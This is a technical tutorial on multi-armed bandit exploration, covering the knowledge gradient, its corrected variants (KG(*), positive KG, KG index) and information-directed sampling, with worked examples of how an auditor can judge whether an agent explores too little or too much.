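Arm 3 looks worse than arm 4 but has a higher KG because the agent is much less certain about it. The most valuable arm to observe is the one that looks best, since a disappointing result would lead the agent to switch. An auditor who counts only pulls of arms that look worse than the best one as exploration would miss the value of observing the best-looking arm.

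Powell and Ryzhov also give formulas for exponential, Poisson and uniform rewards, but say they usually approximate with the normal distribution, because estimates from even five or so experiments can be close to normal. That may be fine for choosing experiments, but it is risky for an auditor, who needs the exact two-outcome sum to claim a guaranteed loss. In the stopping example above, the normal formula gives the value of one observation as 0.066 instead of 0.083. If the known arm's expected reward were 0.7, the true value would be zero, because one success raises the unknown arm's expected reward only to 2/3, but the normal formula gives 0.009. If each observation reduces reward by 0.005, the auditor would then report a minimum shortfall of 0.004 based on a plan that actually loses 0.005.

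### When every pull also pays

The stopping example is an offline problem, meaning that the agent gathers information first and only its final choice earns a reward. Laboratory work is often like this, since a failed test compound harms no patients. The offline rule is to observe the arm with the highest KG, which is optimal by definition when exactly one observation remains.

In an online problem, such as a bandit, the agent collects the reward of every pull. Suppose s pulls remain, counting the current one. The agent pulls arm a, updates its beliefs, picks the arm that then looks best, and stays with it to the end. Write M for the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The first pull earns μ_a on average, and each later pull earns M + KG_a, so the plan's expected total is

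$$\mu_a+H\,(M+\mathrm{KG}_a).$$

The horizon multiplier H is the sum of the weights on all the later pulls, γ + γ² + … + γ^{s−1}. Edwards and colleagues list its three forms:

$$H=\begin{cases}s-1 & \text{fixed horizon, no discounting}\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{s-1})}{1-\gamma} & \text{fixed horizon with discounting}\\[8pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{endless, with discounting.}\end{cases}$$

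With a discount factor of 0.9 and no limit on the number of pulls, H is 9. This is one less than the effective horizon because the current pull has its own term. With the same discount factor and ten pulls left, including the current one, H is about 5.5.

Since HM is the same whichever arm the agent tries, it can't affect the comparison, and the online score of an arm is

$$\mu_a+H\cdot\mathrm{KG}_a.$$

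The agent pulls the arm with the highest score, then recalculates the scores. The second term of each score estimates the value of what the agent would learn by pulling that arm. Unlike its Gittins index, an arm's knowledge gradient also depends on the best of the other arms, so the auditor has to reconstruct the agent's beliefs about every arm.

Whether an auditor uses the offline or online score can change which choices get flagged. Suppose the unknown arm again has a uniform prior, but the known arm's expected reward is 0.6. A success would raise the unknown arm's expected reward to 2/3, so its KG is ½ × (2/3 − 0.6) = 1/30. The known arm's KG is zero, so the offline rule would always observe the unknown arm. Online, the first pull gives up 0.1 in expected reward and adds 1/30 to each later pull, so the one-step plan increases expected total reward only if H exceeds 3, meaning that at least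 five pulls remain. With three pulls left, solving the Bellman equation shows that the best policy is to stay with the known arm, so an auditor who applied the offline rule would wrongly flag an agent that did this.

### What the online score guarantees

An agent that recalculates its scores after every pull expects to earn at least as much as it would under its original plan. After seeing the first reward, it can still commit to the best-looking arm. Its new plan is at least as good as committing, because it could pull that same arm next and KG is never negative. The same argument applies at every later pull.

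The one-step plan can also serve as the comparison policy for a minimum shortfall, with no need for simulation. An agent that commits for good under its current beliefs can earn at most M on each remaining pull, or (1 + H)M in total. Subtracting that from the value of the plan gives

$$\text{shortfall of committing now}\;\ge\;\max_a\big\{H\cdot\mathrm{KG}_a-(M-\mu_a)\big\}.$$

The bracket is the expected gain on later pulls minus the reward forgone on the first. In the example with the known arm at 0.6 and 100 pulls left, it is 99/30 − 0.1 = 3.2. An agent that plays only the known arm therefore loses at least 3.2 on average. Before applying this bound, the auditor must establish that the agent has committed to the known arm and isn't postponing exploration.

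The inequality also applies to the arm that already looks best. An agent committed to that arm whatever happens loses at least H times the arm's KG. Such an agent has chosen the right arm to pull, but its mistake is that it would not switch after bad results.

The minimum is closer to the true loss when later learning is worth less. In the known-standard problem at a lead of 1, with two pulls left, the one-step plan gains −0.0357 + 0.0446 = 0.0089 over playing the known arm. That equals the exact value in the Bellman table, because the agent has only one pull left after the first in which to use what it learns. With nine pulls left, the plan gains −0.0357 + 8 × 0.0446 = 0.321, while the exact figure is 0.440. The difference comes from learning after the first pull, which the one-step plan leaves out.

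### Correlated arms

So far each pull has changed the agent's belief about one arm only. With normal distributions the calculation also works for correlated arms, such as two tools that query the same database. A pull of arm a then moves every estimate, but all the movements depend on a single standard normal variable Z:

$$\mu_i^{\text{new}}=\mu_i+s_iZ,\qquad s_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(i,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_W^2}},$$

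where Cov(i, a) is the covariance between the agent's beliefs about arms i and a. Each arm's new estimate is then a straight line when plotted against Z, with s_i as its slope. For any value of Z the agent would choose the arm whose line is highest.

Powell and Ryzhov sort the lines by slope, drop any that are never on top, and find the points c_1, c_2, … where one remaining line overtakes the next. Numbering those lines in order of slope,

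$$\mathrm{KG}_a=\sum_j (s_{j+1}-s_j)\,f(-|c_j|),$$

with the same function f as before. With independent arms this reduces to the earlier formula.

An auditor who wrongly assumes that arms are independent can overstate or understate the KG. For example, suppose two arms have the same expected reward, each with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. If the arms are independent, each has a KG of 0.282. If their correlation is 0.8, each has a KG of only 0.056, because a good result raises both estimates and leaves little difference between them. The formula for independent arms then gives five times the correct value, and any minimum shortfall calculated from it could be wrong.

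For the opposite error, suppose the expected rewards are 10 for a known arm, 10 for arm B and 5 for arm A. The beliefs about A and B again have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the noise variance is 1. Arm A has practically no chance of becoming the best, so the formula for independent arms gives its KG as almost exactly zero. But A's result is also evidence about B, and with the correlation included, observing A is worth 0.226, about 80 per cent as much as observing B directly. In an offline problem, testing A can be the right choice if its tests are much cheaper, but an auditor who ignored the correlation would consider them a waste.

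It is less clear how much the correlated calculation improves an agent's choices. Powell and Ryzhov compared two versions of the knowledge gradient that both learn from correlated results, but only one considers the correlation when deciding what to observe. They found considerable value in considering it. Edwards and colleagues tested the method online, on bandits with normal rewards, and found that with correlated arms it had no apparent advantage over competing policies that would justify the extra computation.

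### The cost of computing it

Independent arms require little computation. With ten success-or-failure arms, an auditor needs two updated estimates per arm, or twenty in all, even though the exact recursion is infeasible to compute. The length of the horizon doesn't change this number because it affects only the multiplier.

Correlation adds computation. The auditor must sort M slopes for each of the M arms, which takes on the order of M² log M steps altogether. With 1,000 arms that is about ten million steps, which is still easy for a computer. For much larger problems, even storing the covariances becomes difficult. Powell and Ryzhov describe a drug-discovery project with 87,000 possible combinations, for which a full covariance table would have about 7.6 billion entries. The researchers instead used a linear model of the combinations' values, which let them search with only a few hundred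 experiments.

When no formula exists, an auditor can estimate KG by simulation. The steps are to draw a possible reward from the agent's current beliefs, update the beliefs, record the best expected reward, and average over many draws. If the updates are exact, the errors average out. If each updated estimate comes from a noisy simulation, taking the highest one makes the KG estimate too large on average. The auditor should then use one set of draws to decide which arm looks best after each reward and a fresh set to estimate that arm's expected reward.

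## When the knowledge gradient asks for too little or too much exploration

KG measures the value of the next observation exactly but leaves out what the agent could learn from later ones. In the known-standard problem, an agent that follows KG therefore explores too little and never tries the unknown arm, however many pulls remain. When several arms are uncertain, the agent can also explore too much, by pulling an arm that has both a lower expected reward and less left to learn about than another arm.

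### Proofs for the offline rule

The reassuring results are for offline problems with normally distributed rewards. KG is optimal when one measurement remains. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik show in the online supplement to *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs* that its gap to the optimal policy also shrinks to zero as the number of measurements grows, because the agent eventually finds the best alternative. Wang and Powell (2016) add in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* that with only two alternatives, KG is optimal for any number of measurements.

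For budgets between one measurement and infinitely many, a rough bound follows from the normal formula. With independent arms, one observation of arm a is never worth more than 0.399 σ̃_a, which is its value when the arm is exactly level with its best rival. If N observations remain, KG therefore falls short of the optimal policy by at most

$$(N-1)\times 0.399\times \max_a \tilde\sigma_a .$$

The factor is N − 1 because no policy can gain more from the first observation than KG does. In the five-arm example from Powell and Ryzhov, the largest σ̃ is 4.90, so each observation after the first adds 1.95 to the possible gap. The most valuable single observation is worth only 0.749, so the bound is not very informative.

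Wang and Powell derive a guarantee that KG, with N measurements, achieves at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N of the best possible value. This fraction is 0.75 for two measurements and never drops below 0.632. The guarantee's weakness is that it assumes submodularity, meaning that an observation is never worth more after other observations than before them. Wang and Powell prove submodularity for two alternatives with equal starting estimates, but they also prove that a stronger version, which must hold after every possible sequence of results, fails for every independent normal prior.

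The guarantee's other weakness is that it leaves out the part of a good sequential policy's advantage that comes from letting early results decide where to measure next. Wang and Powell calculate what each possible division of the measurements among the arms would be worth if the agent had fixed it in advance, then weight that value by the probability that the policy ends up with that division. So an auditor can't read 0.632 as a guaranteed share of the improvement that an agent could have achieved. In Wang and Powell's experiments, with budgets of five measurements per arm, no policy was best on every problem or by every criterion, and they conclude that theoretical guarantees don't reliably indicate which policy will do best.

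Finding the best arm eventually is also a weak property, since an agent that measures all arms equally often has it too. Yang, Gao and Ho proved in *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2023) that the probability of selecting the wrong arm falls more slowly under KG than it could, because KG measures the best arm too rarely and the others too often.

According to their formulas, if ten arms are equally noisy and nine trail the best by the same distance, KG gives each arm a tenth of the measurements in the long run, the same as equal allocation. The fastest method gives the best arm a quarter, because every comparison involves that arm. KG therefore needs about 25 per cent more measurements to reach the same very small error probability. Yang and colleagues propose a version that looks one step ahead at the probability of selecting the best arm instead of the expected reward, and they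 prove that its error probability falls at the fastest possible rate.

This result is about errors in identification, which don't always mean much lost reward. Choosing the second-best of two nearly equal arms counts as a full error but loses almost no reward. The result shows that KG is the wrong standard for an agent whose only task is to name the best arm, but not that KG loses much reward in a bandit problem.

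### Why one observation can be worth nothing

Information doesn't always have diminishing returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces this point to a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. When an agent has finitely many options, each sensible option is the best choice over a range of beliefs. If the agent's belief lies well inside one of those ranges, a small amount of evidence can't move it out. The agent would make the same choice whatever the evidence showed, so the evidence is worth nothing. A larger amount might change the choice and be worth a good deal.

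The effect is easy to calculate when rewards are normal. Suppose a known arm has a mean reward of 0, and the agent estimates the unknown arm's mean reward at −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Each observation has a noise standard deviation of 5. If the agent takes n observations of the unknown arm and then chooses between the arms, the normal KG formula still applies, but with σ̃ replaced by the typical distance that the n observations together move the estimate, here √(n/(n + 25)).

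| Observations | Value of all of them | Average value per observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000006 | 0.000000006 |
| 10 | 0.0064 | 0.0006 |
| 26 | 0.0261 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0592 | 0.0006 |

The total value of the measurements rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Wang and Powell call this an S-curve and attribute it to measurements so noisy that a single one contains too little information to matter. Frazier and Powell prove that the value is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once the agent has measured each alternative often enough.

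KG uses only the first row. In a bandit problem, each pull of the unknown arm in this example gives up an expected reward of 1, so KG would choose it only if more than 160 million pulls remained. A plan of 26 pulls followed by a final choice becomes worthwhile with about 1,020 pulls remaining. With normal rewards and an uncertain arm, KG is never exactly zero, but it can be too small to matter in practice.

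The same curve explains why it can be right to ignore some alternatives completely, the paradox that Frazier and Powell describe. If the example has a second unknown arm with the same prior as the first, and the agent has 26 free observations, using them all on one arm is worth 0.0261. Splitting them equally is worth at most 0.0209, because 13 observations of either arm are worth only 0.0104.

### The known-standard problem at long horizons

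With success-or-failure rewards, KG can be exactly zero. This happens at the start of the known-standard problem, where one success would not change the choice. The horizon multiplier leaves KG at zero, so the unknown arm's online score stays at 0.35 and the known arm's at 0.5, whether 10 pulls remain or a million.

Two successes in a row would be enough, so the rule used earlier to prove a minimum shortfall reveals value that KG misses. It gives up on the unknown arm after a first failure and stays with it only after two successes. The trials cost 0.1625 on average, and each remaining pull adds an average of 0.015625. With N pulls in total, the plan's expected gain over never exploring is

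$$-0.1625+0.015625\,(N-2).$$

The gain first becomes positive at 13 pulls. At 1,000 pulls it is 15.4, so an agent that follows KG there has a shortfall of at least that much.

The actual shortfall is about three times as large. A more patient plan is to keep pulling the unknown arm until failures outnumber successes by four, then switch permanently. If the arm is good, the chance of ever switching is (1/3)^4, or 1 in 81. In the other 80 cases the agent stays for all 1,000 pulls and gains 250. If the arm is bad, the excess of failures over successes grows by 0.5 per pull on average, so the agent quits after about eight pulls and loses about 2. Weighted by the prior, the plan gains at least 0.2 × 250 × 80/81 − 0.8 × 2 = 47.8. Someone who knew the better arm from the start would gain 50, so the KG agent's shortfall is between 47.8 and 50, on a total reward of 500.

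A small change in the prior can reverse KG's recommendation. If the unknown arm has a 0.25 chance or less of being good, KG never recommends exploring. At 0.26, one success is just enough to make the unknown arm look better than the known arm, and KG recommends exploring from 50 pulls. At 0.3, it recommends exploring from 10 pulls, while the optimal policy starts at 5. An auditor who relied on KG could therefore reach opposite verdicts on two agents with nearly identical priors, even though the best behaviour for both would be almost the same.

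### Valuing several observations at once

The usual remedy is to value a group of observations instead of one. Powell and Ryzhov treat the S-curve together with a policy called KG(\*), which scores each arm by its highest average value per observation:

$$\mathrm{KG}^{(*)}_a=\max_{n\ge 1}\frac{v_a(n)}{n},$$

where v_a(n) is the value of observing arm a n times and then choosing. The maximum runs only up to the number of observations that the agent could still make. In the example with noisy normal rewards, the best group has 26 observations and the score is 0.0010, against six billionths for ordinary KG.

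In the known-standard problem, one pull of the unknown arm is worth nothing, two are worth 0.0156, three 0.0180 and four 0.0268. The averages per pull are 0, 0.0078, 0.0060 and 0.0067, and larger groups average less than 0.0078. KG(\*) takes the highest average, 0.0078 for two pulls, so an offline agent that uses it would find the unknown arm worth observing.

For a bandit problem, this calculation is still too pessimistic because it assumes the agent will make every pull in the group. An agent that must make both pulls loses 0.30, compared with 0.1625 for one that can stop if the first pull fails. Committing to both pulls is worthwhile only with at least 22 pulls, compared with 13 for the plan that stops after a failure and 10 for the optimal policy. An auditor who has found a promising group size should therefore recalculate its value with early stopping allowed. This requires a small decision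 tree, which is still much easier than solving the whole problem.

### Arms that are worse for both reward and learning

KG explores too little in the known-standard problem, but Edwards and colleagues show that it can also explore too much. They say that one arm dominates another if it has a higher expected reward and its estimate rests on less evidence, counting the prior as evidence. Pulling the dominating arm then offers both more immediate reward and more to learn. In infinite-horizon discounted problems with independent arms, KG sometimes picks a dominated arm, which is never optimal because the Gittins policy never does so.

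Suppose two arms each return success or failure. The belief about arm A is Beta(1,2), equivalent to one success and two failures, so its expected reward is 1/3. The belief about arm B is Beta(1,3), equivalent to one success and three failures, so its expected reward is 1/4. Arm A dominates arm B.

If the agent pulls A and it fails, A's expected reward drops to 1/4, level with B. The agent has no reason to switch, so A's KG is zero. If the agent pulls B and it succeeds, B's expected reward rises to 2/5, which is above A's 1/3. B's KG is therefore

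$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac25-\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac1{60}.$$

The online scores are 1/3 for A and 1/4 + H/60 for B, so KG picks B when H exceeds 5. This happens when the discount factor is above 5/6 in an endless discounted problem, or when at least seven pulls remain in a fixed-horizon problem.

This happens because KG treats the leading arm and its rivals differently. It assigns value to sampling the leader only if a failure could drop the leader's estimate below a rival's, whereas it assigns value to sampling a rival if a success could raise that rival's estimate above the leader's. When success rates are low, a success changes an estimate much more than a failure does. For arm B, a success adds 0.15 and a failure subtracts 0.05. KG therefore assigns value to sampling a rival more readily than to sampling the leader.

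Looking two pulls ahead reverses the order. Two failures on A, which have a probability of 1/2, would lower its expected reward to 1/5, and switching to B would then gain 0.05. Two observations of A are therefore worth 0.025. Two observations of B are still worth only 1/60, or 0.0167, because the agent would gain only if both succeeded. A is the better arm to learn about, but observing it has no value until the second observation.

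KG also breaks a rule that optimal policies obey. With independent success-or-failure arms, if an arm is the right choice and it succeeds, it is still the right choice on the next pull. Suppose the KG agent above has a discount factor of 0.9, pulls arm B and sees a success. B now has an expected reward of 2/5, and its KG is zero because a failure would only lower its expected reward to the same level as A's. A's KG is now 1/30, so its score is 1/3 + 9/30 = 0.63 against 0.40 for B, and the agent switches to A even though B has just succeeded.

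An auditor can check an agent against both properties without calculating KG. If the agent switches arms immediately after a success, either pulling the first arm or switching away from it was wrong, or both were, barring exact ties. If it pulls a dominated arm in an infinite-horizon discounted problem, that pull was wrong. Both tests require independent arms and accurate knowledge of the agent's beliefs, and neither measures how much reward the agent lost.

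When rewards have no upper limit, as with exponentially distributed rewards, the asymmetry can be extreme. Suppose the lowest possible reward is 0, the leading arm's estimate is 2 with the weight of one observation, and the rival's estimate is 0.9 with the weight of ten. Even the worst result would lower the leading arm's estimate only to 1, which is still above the rival's, so KG gives no value to observing the leading arm. It gives a positive value to observing the rival, although the agent already knows that arm well. Edwards and colleagues cite later work showing that, for this reason, the offline rule may never pick the arm that looks best. The online rule eventually returns to that arm as the rival's KG shrinks.

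### How much reward the errors cost

Whether these errors matter depends on the success rates and on how heavily future rewards are weighted. Edwards and colleagues tested KG on success-or-failure arms with discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99. They calculated returns by dynamic programming for two arms and otherwise estimated them from 160,000 simulated runs per problem, always drawing the true success rates from the agent's own prior. With two arms and uniform priors, a greedy agent that always pulled the best-looking arm lost between 0.64 and 1.77 per cent of the optimal reward, and KG lost less. Thompson sampling lost 1.3 to 4 per cent with two arms and 6 to 15 per cent with ten. By these figures, KG's bias is small when the priors are uniform.

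Even in that favourable case, KG made both kinds of error. At the lower discount factors, a large part of its loss came from pulling dominated arms. As the discount factor rose, failing to plan for later learning became the more important cause. With ten arms, KG rarely pulled dominated arms, because at least one arm usually had an expected success rate above one half, and KG chose such an arm over the dominated ones.

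KG did much worse when success rates were low. Edwards and colleagues fixed the discount factor at 0.98, where exploration should be worthwhile, and moved the priors towards lower success rates, from Beta(1,1) to Beta(1,10). KG deteriorated until the greedy policy beat it, with both two arms and ten. A version of KG that could not choose dominated arms did far better, so those choices explained much of the loss. The pattern held when the priors had low averages but left more room for a very good arm. They conclude that unmodified KG is unlikely to work well for advertising, where only a small share of users respond. An auditor should be equally careful about using KG to judge agents that attempt tasks they rarely complete.

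With exponential rewards, all the modified versions earned more than KG at every discount factor tested. Forbidding dominated arms helped, but correcting the asymmetry helped more, which shows that the asymmetry also distorts choices between arms when neither dominates the other.

Normal rewards are the most favourable to KG. They are unbounded and symmetrically distributed, so KG never picks a dominated arm. But it still misjudges how much reward an agent should give up to pull the less familiar arm. Edwards and colleagues compared this amount with the one implied by the Gittins index at a discount factor of 0.95. KG's amount varied too little with how much information the agent had about the more familiar arm, so KG explored too much in some states and too little in others. When the two arms had similar priors, it mainly explored too much.

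KG's performance also depended on the precision of the observations. In tests with ten arms, KG did well when observations were precise, since one pull then reveals most of what there is to learn. It was weakest at intermediate precision. With very noisy observations, learning took so long that a greedy approach was effective again. With a fixed horizon and no discounting, KG outperformed the best modified version from 60 pulls onwards, but only by very small margins.

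These tests also show that KG's early success was weak evidence that it was close to optimal. In 2012, KG beat an approximate Gittins policy that was then considered the state of the art, but Edwards and colleagues found that this approximation could lose more than 38 per cent of the optimal reward when the discount factor was 0.9 and observations were precise. In problems with correlated arms, they found that a KG agent did worse when it used the correlations both to choose arms and to update its beliefs than when it used them only to update its beliefs. They say the reason is unclear.

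### Three repairs

The simplest repair, non-dominated KG, picks the arm with the highest KG score among those that no other arm dominates. A second version, positive KG, corrects the asymmetry. It sets a threshold as far above the leading arm's current estimate as the rival's estimate is below it, then scores the leading arm by the expected amount its new estimate would exceed that threshold. In the example, A's estimate is 1/3 and leads B's by 1/12, so the threshold is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. A success, which has probability 1/3, would raise A's estimate to 1/2, which is 1/12 above the threshold. A's learning value is therefore 1/3 × 1/12 = 1/36, which is higher than B's 1/60.

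The third repair, the KG index, scores each arm separately, as the Gittins index does. It compares the arm with an imaginary known arm that pays λ per pull and finds the λ at which one trial pull followed by a final choice just breaks even. For a success-or-failure arm with expected reward p, which would rise to p⁺ after a success, the condition is

$$p-\lambda+H\,p\,(p^+-\lambda)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{p+H\,p\,p^+}{1+H\,p}.$$

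The index is an average of p and p⁺, with more weight on p⁺ when the horizon is longer. (The closed formula printed in the paper appears to contain a misprint: for a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9 it gives a value above 1, which no success rate can reach.)

The table shows each method's scores in the example at a discount factor of 0.9, where H is 9. The scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

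| | Arm A, Beta(1,2) | Arm B, Beta(1,3) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.333 | 0.250 | A |
| KG | 0.333 | 0.400 | B |
| KG(\*) with the same multiplier | 0.446 | 0.400 | A |
| Positive KG | 0.583 | 0.400 | A |
| KG index | 0.458 | 0.354 | A |
| Gittins index | 0.500 | 0.380 | A |

KG(\*) makes the right choice here, but its learning value per pull is 0.0125 for A and 0.0167 for B, so it would wrongly switch to B once H exceeded 20, at a discount factor of about 0.95. Edwards and colleagues prove that positive KG avoids arms whose evidence exceeds the dominating arm's by at least one observation, and that the KG index never picks a dominated arm.

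The KG index can never exceed the Gittins index, because it counts only one chance to learn from the arm, and extra chances can only add value. In the table it falls short by 0.042 for A and 0.026 for B. Because the shortfall differs between arms, KG indices can rank arms in the wrong order in other cases. The KG index performed well in the success-or-failure tests at lower discount factors and less well at higher ones, where the later learning it leaves out matters more. For normal rewards, Edwards and colleagues conjecture from extensive calculations that it never explores too much, but they have no proof.

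An index also makes it easier to judge agents that pull several arms at once. The auditor scores each arm and takes the highest few. With KG, the auditor would have to score every combination, and there are 1,140 ways to pick three arms out of 20.

### When a KG flag is sound

With one uncertain arm and one known arm, KG can explore too little but never too much. The best policy either pulls the uncertain arm first or never pulls it. Suppose the uncertain arm has the lower expected reward but the higher KG score. Then pulling it once and choosing an arm for good afterward earns more than staying with the known arm, so the best policy must start with the uncertain arm. If the uncertain arm has the higher expected reward, the agent should pull it, and KG recommends doing so.

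In such a problem, the optimal policy therefore picks the uncertain arm whenever KG does. If the agent pulled the known arm instead, an auditor can flag that pull as a mistake, provided the prior and horizon are right and the calculation uses the exact outcome probabilities. The flag gives little indication of how large the mistake was, because an agent that only delayed exploring by one pull may have lost almost nothing.

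Pulling the uncertain arm when KG recommends the known one doesn't show that an agent explores too much, because that choice may be optimal. In the known-standard problem, an auditor who treated KG as the correct amount of exploration would wrongly conclude that the optimal agent explores too much at every horizon of 10 pulls or more.

With two uncertain arms, the argument for the first flag no longer holds. An agent that passes over one uncertain arm may still learn by pulling the other, so it is no longer choosing between exploring now and never exploring. For arms A and B at a discount factor of 0.9, KG recommends B, but the optimal policy pulls A. An auditor who flagged the agent for neglecting B would therefore be wrong.

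The same KG value can still support the claim that committing permanently to A is suboptimal. Pulling B once and then committing to whichever arm looks better earns an expected 0.25 + 9 × (1/3 + 1/60) = 3.40, while always pulling A earns 3.33. An agent that would never leave A therefore falls short of the optimum by at least 0.067. But the optimal agent also pulls A first, so to make this claim the auditor needs evidence of how the agent would respond to failures on A, such as a run in which A keeps failing and the agent stays.

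## Computing the information ratio and information-directed sampling

KG assigns no value to a first pull of the unknown arm in the known-standard problem, but the pull changes what the agent believes. A success raises the probability that the unknown arm is good from 0.2 to 0.43, and a failure lowers it to 0.08. Information-directed sampling (IDS) values such changes even when they don't yet affect the next choice. Computing it therefore requires measuring how uncertain the agent is about which arm is best and how much one pull reduces that uncertainty.

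### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a question with a fixed list of possible answers. If answer i has probability p_i, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

The term −ln p_i is small for an answer the agent expects and large for one it doesn't, so entropy is the agent's average surprise on learning the answer. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and highest, at ln K, when all K answers are equally likely. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, or about 0.693 nats.

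In the known-standard problem, the unknown arm is best with probability 0.2, so the entropy over which arm is best is −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.500 nats. It falls to 0.271 after a failure and rises to 0.683 after a success, because a success leaves the agent close to evenly divided between the two arms. Averaged over possible results, however, an observation never raises entropy. The average here is 0.35 × 0.683 + 0.65 × 0.271 = 0.415, so the pull's information gain, the expected fall in entropy, is 0.500 − 0.415 = 0.085 nats.

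Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the best arm and the observed reward. It is "mutual" because it also equals the amount by which knowing the best arm would reduce uncertainty about the reward. Computing it this way often takes less arithmetic. The unknown arm succeeds with probability 0.35 under the agent's current beliefs, so the result of a pull has an entropy of 0.647. If the agent knew whether the arm was good, the success rate would be 3/4 or 1/4, and the entropy would be 0.562 in both cases. The difference is again 0.085.

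### The ratio of regret to information

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) introduced the information ratio to prove how well Thompson sampling performs. Russo and Van Roy turned it into a rule for choosing actions. The rule uses the information gain g(a) of each arm a and its expected one-period regret Δ(a), which is the reward the agent expects to lose on this pull compared with someone who knows the best arm.

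In the known-standard problem, someone who knew the best arm would earn 0.55 per pull on average. The regret is therefore 0.05 for the known arm and 0.20 for the unknown arm. The information gain is zero for the known arm and 0.085 for the unknown arm.

The agent may also choose at random, pulling each arm a with some probability π(a). Its expected regret and information gain are then the averages Δ(π) and g(π) over those probabilities, and the information ratio is

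$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)} .$$

IDS chooses the arm probabilities that minimize the information ratio, and recomputes them from its updated beliefs after every pull. Measuring information in bits instead of nats changes the ratio's value but not the probabilities IDS chooses.

If the agent pulls the unknown arm with probability q, the ratio is (0.05 + 0.15q)² / (0.0851q). Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.05/0.15 = 1/3.

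| Chance of pulling the unknown arm | Expected regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.2 (Thompson sampling) | 0.080 | 0.0170 | 0.376 |
| 1/3 (IDS) | 0.100 | 0.0284 | 0.352 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.0851 | 0.470 |

When the chance that the arm is good is p, the same calculation gives q = p/(1 − 2p), and IDS always explores if p is 1/3 or more. It therefore always pulls the unknown arm again after a first success, and does so with probability 1/11 after a first failure. The known arm reveals nothing, so the information gain from the unknown arm only scales the whole ratio and doesn't affect q. With the same regrets and a tenth of the information, IDS would still explore a third of the time.

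Because IDS measures only information about the best arm, it can value an arm that could never be best. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, exactly one of K arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, while an extra arm gives a smaller reward that reveals which arm is the winner. With K = 10, the extra arm has an information gain of 2.303 nats and an information ratio of 0.32, while each ordinary arm has a gain of 0.325 nats and a ratio of 2.49. IDS pulls the extra arm once, which identifies the winner. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because it only picks arms that might be best, so it tests the ordinary arms one by one.

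The other effect is that IDS ignores facts that can't affect the choice. Suppose a shop may display as many products as it likes and each customer picks a favourite. Displaying everything is always best, so the shop is certain of the best action however little it knows about customers' tastes. An agent that valued learning those tastes for its own sake might keep displaying worse selections to find out customers' second and third choices.

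### Why the choice is random, and why two arms are enough

IDS chooses actions based only on current beliefs, regardless of how many pulls remain. Russo and Van Roy use the known-standard problem to show why such a rule has to randomise. If a deterministic rule picks the known arm at some belief, the agent learns nothing, so its belief stays the same and it picks the known arm forever. If the rule picks the unknown arm at every belief, the agent keeps pulling it even after overwhelming evidence that it is bad. Either way, there is some prior for which regret grows in proportion to time. The Bayes-optimal policy can be deterministic because it also depends on the horizon.

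An agent can always achieve the smallest information ratio by randomising over at most two arms, which simplifies the search. Each arm can be plotted as a point, with its expected regret on the horizontal axis and its information gain on the vertical axis. By mixing arms, the agent can reach any point in the polygon those points span. All points with the same ratio Ψ lie on the curve g = Δ²/Ψ, a parabola that gets steeper as the ratio falls. The best mixture is where the polygon touches the steepest parabola that still meets it. That point is on an edge, and every point on an edge is a mixture of the two arms at its ends.

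A program can therefore try every pair. An arm with more regret and no more information than another can be dropped. For a pair in which arm i has both more regret and more information than arm j, the best probability of pulling i is

$$q=\frac{\Delta_j}{\Delta_i-\Delta_j}-\frac{2g_j}{g_i-g_j},$$

with 0 in place of a negative result and 1 in place of a result above 1. Seventy arms make 2,415 pairs, which takes a computer almost no time.

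The ratio is undefined when both regret and information gain are zero, which happens once the agent is certain of the best arm. Lattimore and György (2020) add a tiny positive number to the denominator and let it shrink to zero in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*. In the pseudocode of *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026), the agent takes the action with the lowest expected regret whenever no action is informative.

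### Exact, sampled and approximate calculations

The exact calculation is straightforward if the unknown facts have finitely many possible values, each describing one possible world.

1. For each possible world, find the best arm.
2. Add up the probabilities of the worlds in which each arm is best.
3. For the arm under evaluation, find the joint probability of each combination of best arm and observed result. This is the sum, over the worlds in which that arm is best, of the world's probability times the probability of the result in that world.
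4. Compute the information gain as the sum, over all combinations, of the joint probability times the logarithm of (joint probability ÷ product of the two separate probabilities).
5. Compute the regret as the expected reward of the best arm minus the expected reward of the arm under evaluation.

(The pseudocode in Russo and Van Roy's paper mistakenly omits the worlds' probabilities from the third step.) For the unknown arm in the known-standard problem, the joint probabilities are 0.15 for a success and 0.05 for a failure when that arm is best, and 0.20 for a success and 0.60 for a failure when the known arm is best. The fourth step then gives 0.085, as before.

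For success-or-failure arms with continuous priors, the auditor must integrate to find the probability that each arm is best and the expected success rate of every arm given that a particular arm is best. The auditor can work out the case of two unknown arms with uniform priors by hand. Each arm has an expected success rate of 1/2, which rises to 2/3 if that arm is the better one and falls to 1/3 if it isn't. The regret of either arm is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, the information gain is 0.0566 nats, and the information ratio is 0.49.

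With more arms, a computer evaluates the integrals on a grid. In Russo and Van Roy's tests with 1,000 grid points, information-directed sampling took 0.011 seconds to choose one action with 10 arms and 0.19 seconds with 70. The knowledge gradient took less than 0.00004 seconds in both cases.

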